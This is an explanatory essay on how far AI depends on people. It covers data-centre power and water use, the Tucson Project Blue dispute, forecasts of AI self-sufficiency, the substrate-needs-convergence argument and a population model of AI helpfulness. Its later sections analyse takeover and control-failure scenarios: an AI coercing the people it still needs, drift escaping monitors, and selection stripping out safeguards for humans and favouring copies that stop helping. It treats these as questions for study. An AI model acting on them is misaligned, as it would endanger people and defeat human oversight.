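The IEA estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (415 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total. In 2025 they used 485 terawatt-hours, 17 per cent more. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that total electricity demand grew by 3 per cent that year, which would bring the data centres' share to about 1.7 per cent. The IEA projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 per cent of the total. These figures include data centres that mostly store email or stream films. AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and the IEA expects their use to triple by 2030.

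Data centres' electricity use is still modest on a world scale. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that China's electricity demand grew by 5.1 per cent in 2025, to more than 9,500 terawatt-hours. That increase, about 460 terawatt-hours, nearly equals what all the world's data centres used.

The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But generating video, or having a model reason at length or work as an agent, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query, and people are doing more of all of these.

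Water use is harder to add up. Tucson Weekly's *No Extra Water* (2026) reports that each site's exact use is difficult to determine. The total also depends on whether it includes the water used to generate electricity. Hager's *Arizona data centers drive up water demand* (2026) explains that AI data centres around Phoenix use fairly little water on site but a lot of electricity, which takes a lot of water to generate.

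### Project Blue

A global share is also of little use to a town, because a single campus can be the biggest customer its utilities have ever had. Tucson, Arizona, faced this prospect in 2025. The city gets about 70 per cent of its water from the Colorado River, and the state's allotment is due to fall by nearly 30 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *耗水大户台积电没人骂，用水更少的AI数据中心为何惹毛美国人？* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Verge.

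In June 2025 Pima County agreed to sell 290 acres just outside Tucson to a developer, Beale Infrastructure, for a data-centre campus called Project Blue. The sale depended on the city annexing the land, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*. Beale wanted annexation to get access to city water, according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025).

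The Arizona Daily Star reported that the campus would have been the largest single customer of both the water utility and the local power company, Tucson Electric Power (TEP). The City of Tucson's *Project Blue Community Meeting Presentation* (2025) put the first phase's net water use at 440 acre-feet a year, as much as an average golf course or 1,760 houses. (An acre-foot is the water that covers an acre one foot deep, about 326,000 gallons.)

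In return, Beale offered Tucson a projected $97 million in city taxes and fees over ten years, 180 permanent jobs and about 3,000 construction jobs, according to Western Water's *Tucson rejects $3.6B data center proposal* (2025). Beale would also build an 18-mile pipeline for reclaimed water and replace all the water it used. Residents still packed the council's meeting to oppose the deal, and on August 6 the council unanimously rejected it.

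Within three weeks, Beale Infrastructure and TEP had asked the state's utility regulator to approve a supply of 286 megawatts, plus 64 more if TEP could find and buy it, This Is Tucson reported. Running at 286 megawatts all year would use about 2.5 terawatt-hours, around half a per cent of the electricity all data centres used in 2025. In September Beale announced a new design that cools the servers with air and a closed loop of liquid, and uses no other water for cooling.

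Beale turned to groundwater for its remaining needs. The Arizona Daily Star reports that state permits let it pump up to 96.5 acre-feet a year from two wells, less than a quarter of the city's earlier figure. Beale expects to use only 17 to 22 acre-feet, which it compares to the water use of two or three restaurants. Water use at power stations may offset some of the saving, because air cooling usually takes more electricity than evaporative cooling and power stations often use water.

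Once Beale had a way to cool the data centre without city water, the council could no longer stop the project, and Beale replaced the promised pipeline with the wells. Tucson still controlled only its own pipes, and in April 2026 it revoked a construction meter after finding that a contractor had used two acre-feet of city water without permission, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center*. Bacteria living in a legume have a harder time escaping its sanctions, because the plant controls their oxygen and sugar.

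Beale still needed the grid, so the argument over electricity was about who would pay. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC Approves TEP Energy Supply Agreement* (2025) reports that the regulator approved the contract 4–1 that December. The ten-year contract has minimum monthly bills and a fee for ending it early, and the developer pays for any new infrastructure that serves only the campus. Vice Chair Nick Myers expected the deal to reduce transmission costs for everyone else. Commissioner Rachel Walden voted against it because she wanted a longer contract, payments in advance and tougher exit terms, so that existing customers would not be "left holding the bag".

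The IEA notes that a large, steady customer can lower prices by making fuller use of power plants and lines, but can raise them where supply is tight. The actual load is often uncertain, because operators install servers gradually and tend to request a bigger connection than they need at first. If the campus fell short of its plans, the share of the loss passed on to other customers would depend on the minimum bills and exit fee.

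The project is going ahead. The wells are in place, and the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). Local officials are still working on the rules for later projects. In September 2026 the city council debated tightening its limits on large water users (Kimbel-Sannit 2026, *Kicking the water can*). The county was considering standards for cooling and noise, with a decision due in December (Cree 2026, *Pima County ponders tougher data center rules*).

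Residents wanted to protect their water supply and keep their bills low, Beale wanted to make money, and TEP had a legal duty to serve whoever asked. No AI system with aims of its own took part in the dispute, and a steel mill that drew the same power could have caused much the same quarrel. Researchers whom Tucson Weekly consulted said that data centres did not cause Arizona's water shortage. Farming takes about 70 per cent of the state's water. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs a chip plant in Arizona that uses about 4.75 million gallons a day, more in a week than Project Blue's permits allow in a year, although it recycles much of it. 凤凰网 notes that Arizona welcomed that plant, so the volume of water alone cannot explain the anger over Project Blue. Secrecy may have contributed, because local officials had signed confidentiality agreements with the developer and residents at first found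 it hard to learn who was behind the project.

### From the mine to the grid

AI also needs TSMC's factories. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026) maps the whole supply chain, which begins in mines for quartz, gallium and rare earths, most of them in a handful of countries. Refiners turn the quartz into ultra-pure silicon. Factories etch circuits into it, stack memory chips and package the result. The finished processors go to a few thousand large data centres, and about 600 undersea cable systems carry nearly all the internet traffic between continents.

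A shortage at any stage can hold up the rest. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, partly because developers who can't get a grid connection want to generate their own power. To do so reliably, they have to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Capital investment by five technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and data centres now need more money than such companies can provide themselves. The whole chain therefore also depends on investors continuing to expect a return.

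People are still needed at every stage. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at the research organisation METR, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that farmers have far more machinery than they had a thousand years ago, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and people would starve, as their ancestors would have. Removing the people from any major sector would still cut its output to zero.

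The jobs that are hardest to automate may be small and scattered. In a conversation with Cotra for the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the examples of climbing a telephone pole to replace a cable and crawling under a floor to connect one. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Chip factories also rely on tacit knowledge, which workers learn on the job and never write down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

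### How soon AI could do without people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a test of self-sufficiency. AI systems would pass if, after every human suddenly died, they and their robots and factories could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. At first they might fit more copies onto existing chips by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make chips and build power stations, while repairing what they already had. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency could be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

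In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

They disagree more about robots' bodies than about AI's intelligence. Lee has said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so faster progress in software would not by itself change his mind. He doubts that robots will have hands as sensitive as ours, or bodies that last for years without expensive repairs. A robot that does the job perfectly is still uneconomic if its motor wears out after a week. He also points out that the robots that deliver lunches on pavements worked well six years ago and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still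 haven't.

Cotra thinks that robots are limited mainly by their software, as self-driving cars were. She expects companies to train AI on the tacit knowledge of chip workers because it would be profitable, and she expects more capable systems to work out unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and by trial and error. This argument seems stronger for chip factories, where demand is enormous, than for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the supply chain. For those suppliers, her argument depends on general-purpose robots that can learn almost any physical job. She also thinks AI might bypass robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. It is hard to rule this out or to predict when it might happen.

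Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which can't yet do much useful work. Output has been doubling every six months, but they don't trust the trend because it started from such a small base. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40, so current production would be enough for only roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all the gears went to them.

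If robots suddenly became good enough to replace most manual workers at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. To reach 10 million, people would first have to build the equivalent of about 20 of Tesla's largest factories. Building them would take about 40,000 construction workers, and staffing them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people. The estimate leaves out robots that help build robots, which would speed up production once enough of them existed.

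AI might direct people who do physical work long before robots can do all of it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that this will probably happen before factories are fully autonomous, since it requires only cognitive advances. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Such an AI would still depend on people, much as Butler's farmer depends on his sheep.

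Cotra therefore wants researchers to track how many people AI needs. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI system trying to seize power might need to coerce or win over only them. Lee doubts that the number could fall so far without robots that can do nearly everything, because the remaining jobs are spread all over the world. Nobody has made a careful count yet, but Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AI systems running. Factories making 10 million robots a year would need several years to build one per worker, although a robot that worked day and night might replace more than one worker.

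## The argument that machines' physical needs will make Earth unlivable for people

AI systems that passed Cotra's test could run mines, chip factories and power stations without human help. They would no longer have the reason Butler gave for treating people kindly, but they wouldn't necessarily harm people. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that such systems would eventually kill everyone, even if their makers gave them good intentions, through a process they call substrate-needs convergence. Ellen learned the argument from Landry, his mentor, and has published several versions of it, the fullest being *Deconfusing AI and Evolution*. Its supporters conclude in *Substrate Needs Convergence* that the only way to be safe from this kind of AI is not to build it.

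### From worn parts to a changed planet

Ellen calls such self-sufficient machinery "fully autonomous AI", and he counts its refineries and power stations as part of it. Reduced to five steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Hardware wears out, so an AI that is to last without people must keep making new parts, along with everything those parts require.
2. The parts and the code stored in them vary. Variants that happen to secure their own upkeep or copying become more common, whether or not anyone intended it.
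3. The conditions that help these parts last and multiply differ from the conditions people need.
4. No control system can detect and correct all the effects that so many changing parts have on the world, so some effects that favour the parts and harm people will escape it.
5. Those effects build up until people can no longer survive in the environment.

In *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed*, Ellen explains that people need to be at around room temperature all their lives because their bodies run on constant reactions between organic molecules. Hardware consists of hard materials that barely react at the temperatures and pressures on Earth's surface. (His example is SO₂, which is a gas. He presumably means SiO₂, the main ingredient of sand.) Like rock, these materials keep their shape until heated to the temperature of magma. In the fullest version of his argument, he gives silicon's melting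 point as 1400 °C. This hardness also makes chips useful. Their atoms stay in place, so factories can make standard parts that all run the same code. In *The Control Problem*, he adds that chips need no oxygen around them and can withstand a wider range of pressures than people can.

Suppose an AI runs a thousand refineries, each with slightly different control software. One version vents a toxic gas instead of filtering it, which saves power, so that refinery produces more. The AI copies that version to other sites because of the higher output. The gas doesn't affect the machines, and no sensor measures it. People downwind fall ill, although no part of the system was meant to harm them.

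The high temperatures are weaker evidence than they may appear, because a furnace at 1400 °C does not need a hot planet around it. Machines that can survive air that would kill us have one less reason to keep it clean, but tolerating such air does not give them a reason to pollute it. Ellen accepts that engineers can measure and control temperature and pressure. He is more worried about countless subtler conditions that he thinks would favour the machines and escape engineers' controls, but this claim is hard to test until someone names some of those conditions.

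### A drift that nobody has to want

A more familiar argument starts from an AI's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book about the danger of superhuman AI. They point out that people dig enormous pit mines because they want things made of metal, not because they have an inborn love of copper or of places a hundred metres underground. People also make silage, which they don't eat, to feed the cattle they do eat. An AI with no interest in the physical world for its own sake could likewise use matter and energy to build more computers, cool its processors or launch probes to collect more resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

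In that argument, the AI plans to take the resources. Landry and Ellen rely instead on selection, which requires no plan and could work against one. Will Petillo, who summarises their reasoning in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, assumes an AI whose goals initially suit people because, he explains, an AI with hostile or careless goals would probably kill everyone for other reasons first.

The two arguments therefore call for different remedies. If an AI truly valued human life and kept doing so, it would have no reason to strip the planet for its goals. That would answer Yudkowsky and Soares's resource argument, but Landry and Ellen would still expect the AI's parts to drift. The resource argument doesn't require evolution or centuries, and it doesn't depend on what the AI is made of, since even an AI made of flesh could want copper.

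Ellen also uses a version of the resource argument. Where machines and people need the same atoms or energy, he writes, whatever goes to people is unavailable to the machines, so selection would favour code that takes it from people. Competitive exclusion would predict this rivalry. His case thus combines a danger from machines needing different things than we do with a danger from their needing the same things, and the second shrinks as their needs diverge from ours.

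### Workers made of flesh

Petillo asked Ellen whether the argument would still apply if companies bioengineered creatures to do the work of advanced AI. Ellen answered that it would not, or only to a limited extent. He was still concerned about what these enslaved creatures might bring about in the long run, and he added that the original problem would return if they managed to upload their minds to networked machinery.

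The creatures would meet most of the argument's other conditions. They would wear out and need replacing, and they would vary and evolve, with genes that would probably copy less exactly than a computer file does. They might be as clever as an AI and as hard to control. But they would need breathable air and mild temperatures, so most changes that made Earth unlivable for people would kill them too. Ellen's own account therefore implies that selection and imperfect control are not enough to make the planet unlivable, and that the argument depends almost entirely on the difference in substrate. Landry agrees, writing in the same discussion that "the artificiality itself is the problem".

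In *Deconfusing AI and Evolution*, Ellen thinks much of the argument would also apply to mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Their molecules would have the same chemical formulas as ours, but their metabolism would have to be different. They might be able to consume ordinary organisms that could not consume them. He thinks machines would differ from us far more than mirror life would.

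A shared substrate gives less protection than the exchange may suggest. People breathe the same air as other animals, yet Ellen himself notes that people have begun to cause a mass extinction. The bioengineered workers could leave the air breathable and still take everyone's farmland. In this respect they might even be worse for people than machines, since they would want the same food.

Petillo identifies a real incentive that machines would lack. He thinks humanity has some hope of not destroying its environment because people depend on it and have seen local societies collapse after damaging theirs. An AI on a different substrate could do the same damage without endangering itself. Among people, though, this incentive is fairly weak, because clean air is a public good. A factory owner who pollutes the air breathes only a small share of the smoke, so people have needed laws to protect the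 air.

### Would the parts evolve?

Selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants survive or spread. Ellen notes that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks used the same conditions to argue that competing AI agents would evolve to be selfish. Ellen extends this reasoning to the parts of a single AI, which he describes as a population even if it has one set of goals.

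Variation is the easiest condition to accept, because manufacturing always involves some physical noise and a system that learns keeps changing its own code. Ellen argues that anyone who denies that machines would evolve must believe that none of the quadrillions of variants would ever have any advantage. He is probably right that this is unbelievable, but it follows only that selection would have some effect, which could be very small.

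Inheritance is more doubtful. When a robot's gearbox wears out, the new one comes from a design file and a factory, so a flaw that happened to help the old gearbox is lost. Selection can act on such a flaw only if the flaw affects what the factory makes next. Ellen replies that without people, hardware would make hardware, and the quirks of one generation of machines would influence the next. An AI might also try many variants and copy whichever worked best, as in the refinery example. The AI would then be choosing the test, much as a farmer chooses which sheep to breed, and the danger would be limited to side effects that the test misses.

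Software raises the same difficulty. One reader objected that computers already copy software perfectly a vast number of times a day. Ellen agrees that a computer can use a stored copy to repair a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, but thinks this stops working when the code is supposed to keep changing. Another reader asked why the AI could not store its entire code at many sites, just as nearly every cell in the body carries a full set of genes. It could then keep its central goals fixed while learning new skills. This seems a good reason to doubt that drift is inevitable, though the AI might still apply a fixed goal differently in new situations.

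Petillo compares runaway parts to cancer, which the immune system usually but not always suppresses. The body also supports the other side, because its trillions of cells divide and vary yet mostly work together for decades. One reason is that a cell's genes can normally reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm, so they depend on the whole body reproducing. The parts of an AI would be in a similar position if they could spread only when the whole system built a complete new site. Ellen expects code to spread directly from machine to machine instead. That is closer to the infectious route in the jellyfish experiment, where the algae became more harmful to their hosts. The comparison suggests that the danger depends partly on how the code spreads, which designers could influence.

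### Can anything correct the drift?

Petillo and Ellen both regard the claim about control as the crux. As Petillo summarizes it, an AI would need more control to preserve its values than any system could have. He notes that the pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the chaotic movements of its atoms average out. But when three bodies orbit each other, tiny errors grow until the forecast is useless. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI could not foresee what its own parts would eventually do.

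Ellen gives several reasons to expect this. Errors become harder to define as systems grow. A misspelt word is easy to find, but whether "kill" is an error depends on the context, since it may refer to blocking a bill in a legislature. He argues in *The Control Problem* that monitoring one piece of code takes several others, which have their own side effects, and that the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Checking also takes time, during which a harmful effect may spread too far to contain.

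He also argues that correction would act as a kind of selection. If a control system removes every harmful variant it can detect, the only harmful variants left are those it can't detect, much as resistant weeds survive when a farmer sprays a field. Ellen goes further and compares safeguards for humans to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria. The safeguards would burden the machines without benefiting them, so he expects selection to remove the safeguards.

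But a controller does not always need a long forecast. Engineers cannot predict a space probe's path perfectly, so they measure its position and correct its course along the way. To keep the air breathable, an AI would have to notice that the air was getting worse and stop the cause in time, but it would not have to trace every side effect of every part. This would fail if the damage were sudden or irreversible, or if the monitoring system had drifted. Ellen asks what would correct the monitoring system, and what would correct that second system in turn. The question is fair, but an endless chain of possible failures can still have a very low total risk if each safeguard catches most of what the previous one missed.

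One critic made a similar objection to Petillo's summary, noting that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by using backups and wide safety margins. A defender of the argument cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to closer supervision. Small mistakes had passed through several layers of checks, but the aircraft landed safely and regulators grounded similar ones for inspection. One accident cannot show that failures accumulate faster than anyone or anything can repair them, which must be true for Landry and Ellen to be right.

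A critic of *The Control Problem* argued that an AI that cared about people would notice the danger and choose a different course, leaving nothing important to selection. Ellen replied that this assumes the ability he disputes. Another reader suggested that such an AI would shut itself down, like a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will make him kill his neighbours. Petillo thought this might work in a laboratory, but that if the AI had already spread across the world, the parts hardest to shut down would survive and the shutdown might make matters worse.

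When a reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* asked for the proof that sufficient control is impossible, Ellen answered that people must first understand the premises, which had taken long conversations. New arguments can be difficult, but a claim that no possible system could do something needs a proof that others can check, and the published versions offer intuitive reasons instead. Those reasons make drift a reasonable worry, but not a certainty, for a large, self-sufficient machine economy, especially one in which many AI systems compete and safeguards put their owners at a disadvantage.

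### Centuries, or longer than the sun will last

Even an inevitable process may not matter if it is slow enough. One critic thought the effect might be too small to measure in our solar system before the sun explodes. Landry estimates that it would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the whole ecosystem. In *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed*, Ellen defends this figure by arguing that machines would start with working code and factories, while the first living cells had to start from scratch. Code also spreads faster than genes, and factories can produce new hardware in days to months, whereas people take decades to raise a new generation. He adds that machines would have more to change, because Earth's conditions suit them less than they suit us.

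These reasons suggest that machines could evolve faster than animals, but they do not give a rate. Suppose an AI replaces its parts every five years, and one part in a million carries a variant that harms people. Over 500 years there would be 100 rounds of replacement. The result depends almost entirely on how much faster the variant spreads than the standard part:

| Advantage per round | Share of parts after 500 years |
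|---|---|
| 1% | About 3 in a million |
| 10% | About 1.4% |
| 20% | About 99% |

Inspections that removed 2 per cent of the harmful parts in each round would make the variant with a 1 per cent advantage rarer. To hold back the variant with a 20 per cent advantage, inspections would have to remove about a sixth of the harmful parts each round. Nobody has measured these quantities for a self-sufficient AI, because none exists. Ellen acknowledges that the actual calculations are beyond him, and says that Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg had planned to go through some of the reasoning at a workshop but got distracted.

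*Deconfusing AI and Evolution* gives a trend rather than a rate. Ellen writes that the energy used by technology has grown exponentially for about a thousand years, and that if this continues, waste heat will make Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead (327 °C) in less than 400 years. By a rough calculation that ignores the greenhouse effect, keeping the surface that hot would take nearly 200,000 times as much power as people use today, or about 30 times as much as Earth absorbs from the sun. Energy use would reach that level in 400 years if it grew by about 3 per cent a year.

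The arithmetic is roughly right, but the forecast is weak because the trend would have to continue long after the heat had begun to destroy whatever was using the energy. The calculation also doesn't depend on substrate, since a purely human civilisation would produce the same heat if it used the same power.

Any such countdown would begin only once AI could maintain itself. Ellen does not expect that in the next few years, and he mentions Igor Krawczuk's argument that it may never happen. Krawczuk thinks companies will keep people because they adapt easily, heal themselves and can be laid off in a downturn, whereas a fully automated supply chain would tie up enormous capital.

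### Lovelock's cool Earth

The British scientist James Lovelock drew nearly the opposite conclusion, as he expected machines' physical needs to make them want to preserve organic life. He is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help to keep Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he imagined electronic beings that would develop from AI, live on Earth and think far faster than people. The sun is slowly growing hotter, and too much heat would threaten these beings as well as us, so they would benefit from the plants and other organisms that help to cool the planet.

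His reasoning is a good argument against the idea that different substrates must have entirely different needs. Data centres already use a lot of energy to get rid of heat, and a warmer planet would make this harder. The Earth that Landry and Ellen describe, hot enough to melt lead, would also be too hot for today's computers, since the solder that joins their parts commonly melts at around 220 °C. If selection favours machines that secure their own upkeep, it should to some extent favour those that avoid overheating.

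However, machines could tolerate much more heat than people. A rise of 20 °C would make much of the tropics deadly for us, while the machines might only need better cooling. They would also have no reason to maintain the oxygen in the air, and might be better off without it, because oxygen and moisture corrode metal. So even if machines also need to avoid extreme heat, people could die long before the temperature rose enough to give the machines a reason to limit it.

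Lovelock also argues that organic life would help cool the planet. This is a stronger basis for cooperation than a common need, because it would give machines a stake in forests and plankton, much as Barclay's animals have a stake in the tree that shades them. It would not obviously give them a stake in people, who have recently been warming the planet. Machines would also need organic life less if they found a substitute, such as a sunshade in space. And a cool climate would be a public good among the machines, so competing AI systems could overheat the planet even though all of them needed it cool.

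### Machines that live elsewhere

Machines might also leave most of Earth to us if they had somewhere better to go. In *A New Form Of Life* (2026), the biologist William Haseltine argues that AI is becoming a second form of life, since it reproduces, varies, undergoes selection and uses energy. He does not think its reliance on data centres counts against this, because every form of life depends on something. Viruses rely on cells, and people rely on the atmosphere and a food chain.

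The blogger Joe Huffman discusses the essay in *What Will Be the Ultimate Relationship Between AI and Humans?* (2026). He says Haseltine also points out that space, which has abundant energy and material, is probably a better habitat for AI than Earth. Huffman asks why an AI would then wipe out life on Earth to get more of either. Haseltine himself is less reassuring, writing in a passage Huffman quotes that the possible outcomes "range from extinction to partnership".

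Space has some advantages for machines. Sunlight is almost constant in some orbits, and there is no damp air to corrode metal. But there is no air or water to carry heat away, so machines must radiate all of it, and cosmic radiation damages chips. The mines and factories that make the hardware are also on Earth, at least at first. Ellen dismisses scenarios in which AI stays out of our way as irrelevant edge cases, because he thinks it would keep using Earth's resources for its supply chains. That seems right early on, but he gives little reason to think it would remain true once the machines had mines and factories elsewhere.

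An AI that preferred space might still use Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares mention space probes as a way for an AI to get additional resources, and an AI that always wanted more could take resources from both Earth and space. If machines competed, a lineage that used both might outgrow one that used only space.

Machines would still lose less by sparing Earth if they could also live elsewhere. Suppose that survival is worth 1,000 units to people. If machines have nowhere else to live, they might lose 500 units by sparing Earth, so by Roberts's formula they would need a stake in people of more than 0.5. If they have most of the solar system, they might lose only 1 unit, and a stake of just over 0.001 would be enough. An AI that cared slightly about people might then leave them a habitable planet, but an entirely indifferent one would still have no reason to.

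## A population model of AI that depends on human repair

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly if the machines depended on them. In November 2026 Lo and Zhao, of MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering, turned his conjecture into a mathematical model. In the model, AI systems that leave more copies become more common, so helpful behaviour spreads only if it leads to more copies. The systems don't reason about people or feel grateful to them.

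### Copies that fail together

Each individual in the population model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. Copies that follow the same policy form a lineage, such as a family of models from one developer. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. At three months to a year per cycle, one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

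In each cycle, a self-directed copy spends all the money and other resources it earns on making more copies. A helpful copy first spends a fraction *c* on a service to people, such as public health or the upkeep of infrastructure. If a self-directed copy leaves 1.5 copies in the next cycle and *c* is 0.10, a helpful one leaves 1.35. Alignment in this model is the share of a lineage's copies that help people in a given cycle.

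If every cycle were like this, helpful copies would dwindle. But the copies in a lineage share weights, data centres and power supplies, so a single fault can stop them all. (Lo and Zhao mention the roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI set to work on one mathematical problem in September 2026 as an example of how many copies can run together.) Such a fault, or shock, occurs in each cycle with probability *p*. After a shock, a copy carries on only if people restore it or the lineage can restore it without them.

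People try to restore the copies that helped them. Their targeting accuracy, *s*, is the chance that they restore a helpful copy, and 1 − *s* is the chance that they restore a self-directed one. They never make a mistake when *s* = 1 and do no better than chance when *s* = 0.5. The last quantity, self-sufficiency (*h*), is the lineage's capacity to restore its own copies divided by people's capacity to restore them, so it is zero when the lineage depends on people completely.

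People can help AI recover because a shock that disables it usually spares them, just as a Maasai herder's partner can help because he lives outside the drought. Corrupted weights do not stop a human technician from working, but a long power cut would also stop people's water pumps and hospitals.

### Why a mixed lineage grows fastest

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a simpler case to explain why selection would favour a lineage in which only some copies help. Copies of an AI agent must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In 80 per cent of generations, only the copies that chose the task reproduce, and in the other 20 per cent, only those that obeyed the rule do. A single copy has the best chance of reproducing, 80 per cent, if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage dies out in the first generation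 that requires obeying the rule. The lineage grows fastest when 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent obey the rule, although each copy then has only a 68 per cent chance of reproducing.

Suppose each successful copy leaves two copies, and the task is the successful choice in four generations out of five. Over those five generations, a lineage split 80 to 20 multiplies by 1.6 four times and by 0.4 once, so it grows 2.6-fold. With a split of 90 to 10 it grows 2.1-fold, and with an even split it does not grow at all. Because growth compounds, one near-extinction can undo many good generations. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, connect this result to bet-hedging, in which organisms vary their offspring's behaviour because they cannot predict the environment, and to the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that a gambler's money grows fastest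 in the long run.

Helping people can be a hedge of the same kind. In one example, a lineage cannot restore itself, a shock occurs in one cycle out of 50 (*p* = 0.02), helping lowers a copy's fitness by 0.10 per cycle, and people repair only the copies that help. After 50 cycles with one shock, a lineage in which no copies help has died out. A lineage in which a fifth help is about twice as large as one in which a twentieth help. It is also about 13 times as large as one in which all help, because there every copy has reduced fitness in the 49 normal cycles.

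### The share that selection favours

If people restore copies after shocks but give no other rewards, and target better than chance, the share of helpful copies that grows fastest is:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*h*/(2*s* − 1)

Results below zero count as zero, and results above one count as one. Lo and Zhao call *p*/*c* the hedge. It is large when shocks are common and helping is a small burden. The term with 1 − *s* is leakage, the incentive lost because people also restore copies that did nothing for them. The term with *h* is called substitution because a lineage's own repairs replace those it would get by helping. Leakage and substitution are both divided by 2*s* − 1, the gap between a helpful copy's chance of rescue and a self-directed copy's, so each reduces the share more when the gap is smaller.

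With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, the formula gives these shares:

| Targeting accuracy | No self-restoration (*h* = 0) | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the best case, a fifth of the copies each give up a tenth of their resources, so the lineage gives up 2 per cent overall. This equals the chance of a shock, much like a fair insurance premium. Halving that chance would halve the share of resources given up, so engineers who made AI infrastructure more reliable would also weaken this reason to help people.

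Even with perfect targeting, selection favours giving no help once *h* reaches about 0.20, when AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. The incentive to help could therefore disappear before AI passed Cotra's test of self-sufficiency. If AI couldn't restore itself at all, selection would favour help only if people's targeting were more than about 86 per cent accurate.

Dependence on human repair has no effect unless people target repairs at helpful copies. If people restore every kind of copy equally often, the favoured share is zero, even for a lineage that would die out without them. Helping puts a copy at a disadvantage, helpful copies are rescued no more often than the rest, and any wider benefit to humanity helps rival lineages just as much. Targeted repair plays the same role here as a legume's sanctions against unproductive bacteria.

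People could also reward helpful copies in normal cycles, with data, hardware or money. Let *B* be the reward as a fraction of what a self-directed copy normally earns. Selection then favours a lineage in which every copy helps if:

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*

This has the form of Hamilton's rule, with targeting accuracy in place of relatedness. At 90 per cent accuracy and a cost of 0.10, the reward must be at least 12.5 per cent of normal earnings. A smaller reward still helps. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, a reward of 5 per cent covers half the cost and doubles the favoured share from 0.20 to 0.40.

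The condition resembles Hamilton's rule only in its algebra, since the AI copies are not kin to the people they help, and people in effect reward them for helping. As an incentive, reward has an advantage over rescue because the condition contains neither *p* nor *h*. It could therefore hold even for a lineage that seldom fails and repairs itself perfectly, provided that people still control something that would let it make more copies.

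### Three ways to lose the incentive

A lineage might spend resources on its own backups and repair robots instead of on helping people. Lo and Zhao compare how much restoration each use brings. In one of their examples, shocks occur in 5 per cent of cycles, helping takes 0.10 of a copy's resources, and people target restoration with 95 per cent accuracy. Each unit of resources spent on helping brings 9 units of extra restoration. As long as a unit spent on self-repair brings less than 9, selection favours a lineage in which about 45 per cent of copies help and nothing goes into self-repair. Once it brings more than 9, the share of helpful copies drops straight to zero. At the switch, the lineage still spends about 4.5 per cent of its resources on protection, but people no longer benefit from that spending.

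This sudden change makes it harder to notice dependence weakening and respond in time. The table shows helpfulness declining step by step when self-repair uses none of a lineage's resources, but when it does use them, helpfulness can look stable until self-repair becomes slightly the better option.

An AI population can also outgrow the human help available. Suppose human technicians can restore only a fixed number of copies after each shock. If the AI population doubles, each copy can expect half as much human help, so *h* doubles even though the lineage's own abilities have not changed. With the figures in the table and perfect targeting, a lineage that starts at *h* = 0.01 would lose its incentive to help after growing about twentyfold.

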